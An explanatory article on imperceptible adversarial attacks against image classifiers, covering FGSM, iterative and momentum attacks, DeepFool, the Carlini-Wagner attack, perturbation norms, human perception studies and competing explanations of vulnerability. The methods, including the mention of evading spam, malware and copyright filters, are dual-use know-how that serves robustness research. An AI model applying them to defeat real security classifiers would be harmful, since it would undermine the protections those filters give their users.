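# Imperceptible adversarial attacks on image classifiers: the fast gradient sign method, sparse attacks and low-frequency perturbations

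## What is an imperceptible adversarial attack?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "stop sign". An adversarial attack alters a picture so that the classifier labels it incorrectly, although a person would still label it correctly. The altered picture is an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is the perturbation, written δ. An attack is imperceptible if people do not notice the perturbation, but researchers have used "imperceptible" to mean several different things.

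An attacker can try to hide a change to an image by shifting every pixel very slightly, as the fast gradient sign method does in a single step. A sparse attack changes only a few pixels but may change them a lot. A low-frequency perturbation consists only of patterns that vary slowly across the image.

### Images, scores and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of h by w pixels has hw numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image has 3hw, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard test set, is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Image files usually store each number in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels spaced 1/255 apart.

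A neural network turns this list, x, into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function rescales the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which can be treated as probabilities. The predicted label C(x) is the class with the highest value.

The loss measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label y. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and changes the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image. This gradient has one entry for every number in the image, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. The attacker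 can therefore raise the loss by slightly brightening pixels where the entry is positive and darkening them where it is negative.

### Two ways to pose the attack

Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, set out two forms of the problem. One looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y

The other fixes a budget ε in advance and looks for the most damage within it:

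maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is some measure of the perturbation's size, and x + δ must remain a valid image. (Zhang and colleagues write the budgeted form as minimizing the probability of the true class, which is equivalent when the loss is cross-entropy.) Researchers evaluate attacks of the minimal form by the average size of their perturbations, and attacks of the budgeted form by their success rate at each ε.

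Whether to minimize the perturbation or set a budget for it depends on the purpose. Minimal perturbations are useful for studying how sensitive a classifier is. But Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argue that a real attacker would use the whole budget to make the classifier as confidently wrong as possible. A security test should therefore plot accuracy against a growing budget. For imperceptible attacks, setting the budget also requires somebody to decide beforehand how much change people will overlook.

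An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce one particular label. The distinction matters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard task has 1,000 classes, many of them similar. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that an untargeted attack may only change the label from Siberian husky to Alaskan malamute.

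Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute exact gradients, while a black-box attacker has no access to the weights. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker has the model's scores, only its final label, or a surrogate model to work on instead. Biggio and Roli think that "black box" exaggerates the attacker's ignorance. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and someone attacking an animal classifier can guess that it was trained on pictures of animals.

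An attack built on a surrogate works only if the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also fools the model the attacker cannot see. How well it transfers depends partly on the surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared surrogates at a perturbation budget of 16/255 and found that perturbations transferred better from models with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) than from ordinary ones. Transfer rates are averages over many images, but an attacker with only one try needs to know whether a specific example will fool the unseen model. A 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, summarised in *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), concluded that one can hardly ever predict this reliably.

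### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the three measures that most of the literature uses:

- L∞ size is the largest change to any single number in the image.
- L2 size is the Euclidean length of δ: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- L0 size is the number of pixels changed. In a colour image a pixel counts once if any of its three values differs.

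Suppose two attackers alter the same grey image of 100 pixels, where brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One changes a single pixel by 0.5. The other changes all 100 pixels by 0.05, which is about 13 of the 255 steps from black to white.

| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel by 0.5 | 1 | √(0.5²) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All 100 pixels by 0.05 | 100 | √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5 | 0.05 |

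The two perturbations have the same L2 size, but one is a single speck and the other alters the whole image. An L0 limit of 10 pixels would allow the speck but not the overall change, and an L∞ limit of 0.1 would do the reverse.

L2 size also depends on the size of the image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and changing each by 1/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.5. This is three times the L2 size in the table, even though each individual change is far smaller than those in the table. Some researchers therefore divide the sum of squares by the number of values before taking the root, which gives the root-mean-square change per value (0.05 for both rows of the table). A fourth measure, L1, is the sum of the absolute changes, which is 0.5 for the speck and 5 for the overall change.

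These three distance metrics do not model human vision. Carlini and Wagner use them because earlier work did, and they concede that no distance metric perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

### What "imperceptible" can mean

In the most literal sense, a perturbation is imperceptible when it is finer than the image's stored precision. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observe in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to a perturbation whose every entry is smaller than that. Ordinary rounding removes any change of less than half of that 1/255 step. If every change is that small, the saved file is identical to the original image, and the attack works only on unrounded numbers fed straight into the network.

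Zhang and colleagues consider this a defect in much of the literature. They argue that an attacker wants to publish an image, and a published image stores its pixels as bytes. They add that perturbations have become so small that rounding can alter them substantially. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) proposes rounding each value to a nearby whole number, such as the one just above or below, chosen so that the image is still mislabelled. The smallest change a file can store is one full step, and Carlini and Wagner report that this can be enough to make Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, mislabel images when only the lowest-order bit of each pixel is altered. They call such changes impossible to detect visually, which is plausible, but they infer this from the size of the step.

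In a different sense, an attack is imperceptible if a person who sees the altered image and the original side by side cannot tell which is which. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this an indistinguishable perturbation, because the word emphasizes the comparison. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a test of this type on photographs of faces. Twenty-six volunteers looked at 30 pairs for each perturbation budget and said whether the first image, the second or neither was perturbed. The paper reports that they performed at chance level at a budget of 4/255.

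In a third sense, an attack is imperceptible if someone who has not seen the original image does not notice the alteration. Outside a laboratory, people seldom have the original for comparison. Gilmer and colleagues describe a related category, the non-suspicious input, which only has to look like a real input. Wiyatno and colleagues use "inconspicuous" for changes that may be visible but arouse no suspicion. Researchers can test whether people notice alterations by showing them images one at a time. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which concerns models that process images together with text, participants labelled 50 single images, half of them perturbed, as "perturbed" or "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 steps and 27.4% at 8. Interpreting these percentages requires the false-alarm rate, because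 accuracy on the clean images also fell at the smaller budget. Participants also knew to look for perturbations, unlike a casual viewer.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used a design that falls between a side-by-side comparison and a judgement without the original. In its study, 330 people judged images one at a time, but each set of 50 included the clean version of every picture along with versions perturbed at four budgets. The participants therefore saw the originals, unlabelled and mixed in with the rest.

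If people cannot tell an altered image from its original, and the original looked natural, the altered image should also look natural on its own. But an image can look natural on its own and still differ visibly from its original. For example, people may not notice that a sky has been made a slightly warmer blue until they see the original next to it.

Keeping the true label is a much weaker requirement than any of these. A photograph of a cat with heavy noise added still shows a cat, so a classifier that labels it a dog is wrong. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers will tolerate obvious cropping as long as they can watch the fight. The label still needs a separate check. If somebody redraws a 3 as a convincing 7, someone who hasn't seen the original won't notice the alteration, but a classifier that answers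 "7" is correct.

Authors often call an attack "imperceptible" without saying which of these they mean, and sometimes without testing it on people. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected human ratings of unrestricted attacks, which may recolour or regenerate an image without any limit on ‖δ‖. People easily told the resulting images from authentic ones, contrary to earlier papers' claims.

### From spam filters to near-identical pictures

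Adversarial examples predate the current generation of neural networks. Biggio and Roli trace them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. For some years it seemed possible that nonlinear classifiers were safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy against a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files worked for only 0.025% of the malicious examples.

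Nobody had designed that strategy for a nonlinear classifier. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used the gradient instead, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which dates from 2013 but went online later. Their classifiers compute a function g(x) that is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attack takes repeated small steps that lower g. If a step goes further than a distance d_max from the starting point, the attack moves back to that limit. They thought it was not enough just to cross the boundary, because a defender could undo that by slightly adjusting the decision threshold.

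For PDF files, the inputs were keyword counts. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing objects tends to corrupt a file. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a malicious file past a linear classifier. An attacker without access to the classifier did only slightly worse by training a surrogate on 100 files that the classifier had labelled. Biggio and Roli later described this as the first experiment to show that attacks transfer from one model to another.

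The paper also includes a small image demonstration, in which a linear classifier labels an altered handwritten 3 as a 7. The changes to the pixels can total at most 5,000 grey levels (an L1 limit). In one version, an extra term pulls the image towards known examples of the target class, and the result looks like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The distance limit represents the attacker's effort, or the need to keep a spam message intelligible, and is not meant to make the changes invisible.

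Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to the subject from another direction. They wanted to understand what deep networks learn, and according to Biggio and Roli they expected that changing a label would require visible changes to the object or its background. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the perturbation r that solves:

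minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to C(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

This targeted attack looks for the smallest perturbation r that makes the classifier give image x a chosen wrong label l. The constraint on the label is hard to handle directly, so the attack instead minimises c|r| + loss(x + r, l), where the loss is computed for the wrong label and the constant c sets how heavily the sum penalises larger perturbations. It uses box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the function's curvature from recent gradients and keeps every pixel within its permitted range. The attack repeats the search with different values of c to find a small perturbation that produces the label l. Because a network's loss surface has many local minima, the result only approximates the true minimum.

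Szegedy and colleagues report that the method succeeded for every sample they tried, on small MNIST networks and on two large networks for photographs. They also report that a "relatively large fraction" of the examples fooled other networks too, though the MNIST figures are more modest than that phrase suggests. They split the training digits into two halves of 30,000 and trained a network of the same design on each half. Perturbations made for one network gave the other an error rate of 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations from a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of that size. The perturbations therefore carried over to a network trained on different data, but the effect was strong only when they were well above the minimum size.

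"Intriguing properties of neural networks" calls its perturbation "hardly perceptible" in the abstract and "imperceptible" in the introduction. It supports this with printed examples, which show the original and altered images on either side of their difference magnified ten times, and with an average distortion of 0.006508 over 64 images for AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. If this is the same root-mean-square measure as in the paper's MNIST experiments, it equals about 1.7 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale. The images were selected at random, which strengthens the evidence, but the paper reports no test in which other people tried to tell the versions apart. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues summarised the result by saying that on some datasets, such as ImageNet, the differences "were indistinguishable to the human eye".

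## How does the fast gradient sign method turn tiny changes into a wrong answer?

Szegedy and colleagues had to run a numerical search for every image they attacked. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a formula that needs a single gradient. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every value in the image by the same small amount ε, upwards where the gradient of the loss is positive and downwards where it is negative:

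η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, and η is another symbol for the perturbation δ. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1 (or 0, if the entry is zero) and discards its size.

### The best step inside a box

Close to the original image, a straight-line approximation describes the loss fairly well. Writing g for the gradient at x:

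J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

An L∞ budget lets each ηᵢ take any value between −ε and ε, regardless of the other entries, so the attacker can maximise the sum of the terms gᵢηᵢ one term at a time. Each term is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and size ε, which makes the term equal to ε|gᵢ|. The whole step therefore raises the approximate loss by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

Suppose an image has four pixels, the loss gradient is (0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 0.4), and each pixel can change by at most ε = 0.1. FGSM gives the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which raises the loss by 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.12. Brightening all four pixels by 0.1 would raise it by only 0.02, because the second pixel would cancel most of the increase from the others. Scaling the gradient down until its largest entry is 0.1 gives the perturbation (0.04, −0.1, 0.02, 0.08), which raises the loss by 0.092,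 less than FGSM does, because three of the pixels change by less than the limit.

The method uses the sign function because it limits the perturbation's L∞ norm. An L2 budget limits the combined size of all the pixel changes, and the best step is then proportional to the gradient, η = ε · g/‖g‖₂. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) call this version the fast gradient method in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. To obtain a particular wrong label, an attacker computes the loss for that label and steps in the direction that lowers it.

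The fast gradient sign method takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. This is fast enough to repeat throughout training, which made training on adversarial examples practical.

### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier separates two classes with the score w · x + b. Adding a perturbation η to the image x changes the score by w · η. If each of the n entries of η has size ε and the same sign as the matching weight, every term in w · η is positive and the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The change in the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

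A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values. Suppose that each value's weight has magnitude 0.01 and that ε is 1/255. Each change then moves the score by only about 0.00004, but together the changes move it by about 5.9. In logistic regression, where the score is the logarithm of the odds, a shift of 5.9 can lower the probability of the correct class from 95% to about 5%.

If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.015 (0.01/255 × √150,528). The aligned perturbation moves the score √n, or about 388, times as far, although both perturbations have the same L0, L2 and L∞ sizes. On MNIST, with 784 inputs, the ratio is 28.

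Goodfellow and colleagues use the term "accidental steganography" to describe how the classifier responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights, even though the visible content of the picture is far stronger. In a control experiment that fits the argument about direction, they trained a network on images with random noise of ±ε on every pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without the noise.

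Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. A rectified linear unit, for instance, passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero for the rest. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that such parts make deep networks linear enough for the same easily computed perturbation to work on them.

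### What one step achieved

For logistic regression the straight-line argument is exact, so no perturbation inside the L∞ box increases the loss more than FGSM's. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% on digits perturbed at ε = 0.25.

The best-known example is a photograph of a panda in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", which GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, mislabels after a perturbation of ε = .007. The paper describes the change as imperceptibly small, since .007 is the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts it to real numbers. This implies an input range about 1.8 wide, so .007 is one step on the usual 0–255 pixel scale, not the nearly two steps it would be if inputs ranged from 0 to 1. A change that small makes the claim of invisibility believable,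 but the panda is a single picture chosen as a demonstration.

The figures for whole test sets come from much larger perturbations:

| Test set and model | ε | Error rate on FGSM examples | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shallow softmax classifier | .25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, maxout network | .25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | .1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

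(A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.)

On MNIST, a budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the distance from black to white, or about 64 of the 255 steps. A perturbation of that size leaves a plainly visible grey pattern over the digit, and is about four times the root-mean-square change of roughly 0.06 that Szegedy and colleagues' search needed on their own MNIST networks. Goodfellow and colleagues justify the budget on the grounds that MNIST images are essentially binary, since each pixel records either ink or no ink. A classifier should therefore cope with changes within a range of width 0.5, and people can still read the digits. This reasoning is sound, because ink at 1 falls no lower than 0.75 and paper at 0 rises no higher than 0.25, so a threshold at 0.5 would recover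 a strictly binary digit exactly. However, it shows only that the true label survives, not that the change is hard to see.

The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 does not convert directly into pixel steps because it applies to preprocessed values. These have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the budget is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Two years later, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran a larger test on photographs in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They attacked Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ε from 2 to 128 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Even the smallest values halved the network's accuracy. Enlarging the single step then made little further difference until ε reached about 32, after which accuracy slowly fell to almost zero at 128, where the noise had made the pictures unrecognisable to people as well. A strictly linear classifier would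 not show this plateau, because every increase in ε would push its score further.

### Is linearity really the cause?

To test the linear account, Goodfellow and colleagues moved one MNIST digit along the FGSM direction and plotted the ten logits. The logits followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets of the input space, scattered as densely as the rational numbers among the reals, but in that case the label would have changed repeatedly as ε varied.

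The linear account also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between models. A perturbation can fool another model if it is large enough and points in roughly the same direction as that model's gradient. If different networks learn roughly the same linear function from the same task, they should also make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested other models on examples that fooled a maxout network. When a simple softmax classifier also got them wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points, the figure was 54.3%. When FGSM fooled this network, its average confidence in its wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits.

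Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the dimensionality argument unconvincing. They point out that the change w · η grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score w · x, so their ratio need not change. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51, and trained a linear support vector machine (a classifier that seeks the widest margin between two classes) at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an L2 size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

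This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that high dimension alone is enough.

Enlarging a picture adds little new information, though, because neighbouring pixels largely repeat one another, so the clean score grows along with the number of pixels. When the extra pixels carry independent detail, some of it raises the score and some lowers it, so the clean score grows more slowly than the effect of an aligned perturbation.

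Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem that has no adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight all the pixels in the right half equally. An attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey to reach the decision boundary, and going further produces a real member of the other class. Linearity therefore does not guarantee adversarial examples, because their existence also depends on the direction of the weights.

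#### Boundary tilting

One explanation is that natural images fill only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values and hardly vary in some directions. A classifier's boundary can tilt steeply along such a direction without changing its labels for ordinary images, because none of them lie far out in that direction. But the tilt brings the boundary close to the data, so a small step off the thin region crosses it.

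Tanay and Griffin consider data with a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, but for a point one unit from an untilted boundary, the distance to the boundary falls from 0.99 to 0.16. In their experiments with support vector machines, weak regularisation (little penalty on fitting the training data too closely) produced this kind of tilt.

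The mathematics covers linear classifiers, and its extension to deep networks rests largely on geometric intuition. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) adds the conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt of the decision boundary. A survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), describes a related proposal that training stops moving the boundary once the network classifies an image correctly, which can leave the image close to the boundary.

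#### High-dimensional geometry

Other researchers start from the geometry of high-dimensional space. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over an n-dimensional sphere, and a flat boundary through its centre separates two classes. A typical point is about 1/√n of the radius from the boundary, or under 0.3% when n is 150,528. Almost every point is therefore close to the other class, even though each class covers half the sphere.

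Real images do not cover a sphere evenly, so it matters how far results about spheres carry over to them. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) applies isoperimetric inequalities, which relate the size of a region to the size of its boundary, to networks with random weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) continues this theoretical work. If random networks are vulnerable, training data cannot be the only cause. These results do less to explain why a trained network reacts to one particular faint pattern, or why another trained network reacts to it too.

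#### Features that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the faint patterns are real evidence about the label. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, f is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to each image. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, including features that people can't see.

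Their main experiment tests whether such features carry over to normal images. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a different class for it, and added a small perturbation that made a standard network assign it that class. They then relabelled the image with that class. The training set looks mislabelled to a person, because a picture of a cat might carry the label "dog". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

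With wrong classes chosen at random, the new network got 63.3% of the ordinary test images right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a stricter version, each class always received the same wrong label, so any visible cat features in the training set were consistently paired with the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. The perturbations must have contained something that helps to classify unperturbed photographs, which is hard to explain if adversarial examples are only accidents of one network's decision boundary.

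Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned more from these images were more susceptible to perturbations transferred from the original network, as one would expect if both networks relied on the same features.

They acknowledge that none of this excludes other causes, and they cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features and from which a new network cannot learn to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, because researchers extract them from networks trained with labels.

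#### Too many features for the space

In the most developed recent proposal, the attack exploits superposition, where a network represents more features internally than it has dimensions. The directions that stand for different features then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. On ordinary images, few features are active and this interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many at once so that their interference adds up.

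Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on small artificial networks with a layer that had fewer dimensions than there were classes. They calculated the best perturbation from the arrangement of the feature directions and compared it with the one a gradient attack found. The two had a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones. When they widened the layer to one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. The transfer rate of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the training data forced the networks into the same arrangement.

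The support from real images is narrower. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the interference between classes predicted the side effects of successful attacks. The correlation was 0.89 when the last layer was restricted to two dimensions. It was 0.16 with ten dimensions for the ten classes, although attacks still succeeded. Strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, raised the correlation to 0.79 without explicitly restricting the dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but do not claim that it is necessary.

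Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. When they increased superposition in toy models, vulnerability rose too, apart from one dip, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Nobody has a way to adjust superposition directly in a real network, so in ResNet18, an ImageNet network, they could show only that robustness affects an indirect measure of it. Whether superposition causes vulnerability in real classifiers is therefore still untested.

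Researchers still had no agreed explanation for adversarial vulnerability in July 2026, when *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) listed boundary geometry, non-robust features and local linearity as explanations and proposed another contributor in the networks' intermediate layers. These explanations conflict less than their titles suggest. Local linearity explains why a single gradient guides an attacker so well, while tilting, non-robust features and superposition are attempts to explain why the gradient points towards patterns that people do not notice. The relabelling experiment is the strongest evidence from real photographs, and it supports non-robust features as one cause among several.

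### Taking more than one step

FGSM almost always uses the full perturbation allowed, because it moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by ε, even if a tenth of that would have changed the label. The L2 size of the perturbation is therefore about ε√n, the largest that the box allows. It is still not the most damaging perturbation in the box, because the gradient is accurate only at the starting point. Suppose that changing one pixel by η raises the loss by 0.2η − 2η². The initial slope is 0.2, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 takes the full step, and the loss rises and then falls back to its original value. A step of 0.05 would have raised the loss by 0.005.

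The obvious remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues does this:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. Clipping moves any value that is more than ε from the original back to that limit, and also keeps it within the valid pixel range. If a pixel starts at 0.40 with a budget of 0.1 and reaches 0.52 after three steps, clipping returns it to 0.50. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one level of the 0–255 scale per step and used 10 steps for a budget of 8. Because each step is a whole level, an ordinary 8-bit file can store the attacked image without rounding.

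On ImageNet, BIM fooled Inception v3 more often than FGSM at budgets below 48, with finer perturbations that damaged the image less. Kurakin and colleagues also ran a targeted version that aims for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, such as "aeroplane" for a picture of a dog. This version fooled the network on most images even at fairly small budgets. They limited their later experiments to budgets of 16 or less because they judged that people would see such changes as slight noise, if at all.

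*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the more general name projected gradient descent (PGD). After each step, the attack projects the image onto the nearest point within the budget. For an L∞ budget this is the same as clipping, but projection also works for L2. The paper's version also starts from a random point inside the box and can be repeated from many such points. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that another common version starts at the original image and takes T steps of size ε/T. These steps can never leave the box, so the attack needs no projection onto it.

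Mądry and colleagues used random starts to check whether the attack gets stuck. For several images, they ran PGD from 100,000 starting points. The runs ended at perturbations that were far apart, often nearly at right angles to one another, but their final losses were similar. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that there might be isolated perturbations with much higher losses that gradient methods seldom find.

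A classifier can appear safer against a one-step attack than against one with many steps. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had hardened by adversarial training, with a budget that let each pixel value change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing it only with FGSM would have overstated its robust accuracy by about ten percentage points. Mądry and colleagues also cite a more extreme case from earlier work, which reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the attack behind that figure must have been too weak.

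### Momentum, and attacks on unseen models

More steps make a perturbation fit the attacked network better, but often at the cost of transfer. Dong and colleagues describe this as overfitting: the iterative attack settles into a peak of one network's loss that other networks do not share. Their remedy is momentum, a running total of past gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)/‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁,  xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

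Dividing each step's gradient by the sum of its absolute values gives every step the same weight in the total. The factor μ sets how much of the earlier gradients the attack keeps, and setting μ = 0 gives the ordinary iterative attack. Directions that persist from step to step build up, while those that keep reversing cancel out.

Dong and colleagues made perturbations on Inception v3 and tried them on other ImageNet networks. The success rates were:

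| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2 with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| Iterative FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| With momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

Iteration without momentum fooled the attacked network more often than the single-step method did, but it fooled the other three networks less often. Adding momentum kept the perfect white-box success rate and gave the best transfer, though the attack still failed on most images for every unseen network. To improve transfer further, Dong and colleagues attacked several networks together by averaging their logits. They reasoned that a perturbation that fools many models probably exploits a weakness that others share.

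One-step perturbations have another practical advantage when images are printed and photographed. Wiyatno and colleagues report that when Kurakin and colleagues did this with their adversarial images, those made with FGSM remained adversarial most often and those aimed at the least likely class did so least often.

### Looking for the smallest change

FGSM, BIM and PGD all work within a fixed maximum perturbation size. An attacker who wants the smallest possible change must locate the decision boundary, which takes one calculation for a linear classifier. Suppose the correct class scores 0.06 higher than a wrong class, and let g = (0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 0.4) now be the gradient of the wrong class's score minus the correct one's. The shortest path to the boundary in L2 distance runs along g and has length 0.06/‖g‖₂, or about 0.088. FGSM with ε = 0.1 also crosses the boundary, but its perturbation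 has an L2 size of 0.2. Its L∞ size is also twice what is needed, since moving each pixel by 0.05 in the direction of the gradient's sign would reach the boundary.

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, applies this calculation repeatedly to a nonlinear network. At the current image, it approximates each class's score by a linear function and calculates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class. It steps to the nearest boundary, recomputes the gradients there and repeats until the label changes, usually overshooting slightly to make sure it crosses the boundary. A few steps are often enough. Because each step goes to the boundary that appears closest, the attacker cannot choose the resulting label, and the attack can miss a shorter route that its early approximations did not show.

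*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) builds on the same idea. Its attack pulls its steps back towards the original image, restarts from random points nearby and, after crossing the boundary, moves back to shorten the perturbation. Without the pull towards the original, the attack amounted to an improved DeepFool, and it did worse on an MNIST network with adversarial training.

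Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack is slower and more thorough. Like Szegedy and colleagues' search, it combines the size of the perturbation and the success of the attack in one sum:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),  where f(x′) = max(largest other logit − target logit, −κ)

The function f is positive while another class scores higher than the target and stops falling once the target leads by κ. With κ = 0, raising the target's score beyond that point no longer lowers f, so the attack can reduce the perturbation instead. A larger κ produces a more confident mistake but requires a larger change. Using logits matters because cross-entropy barely responds to small changes when a network gives one class almost all the probability, so attacks based on it have very weak gradients.

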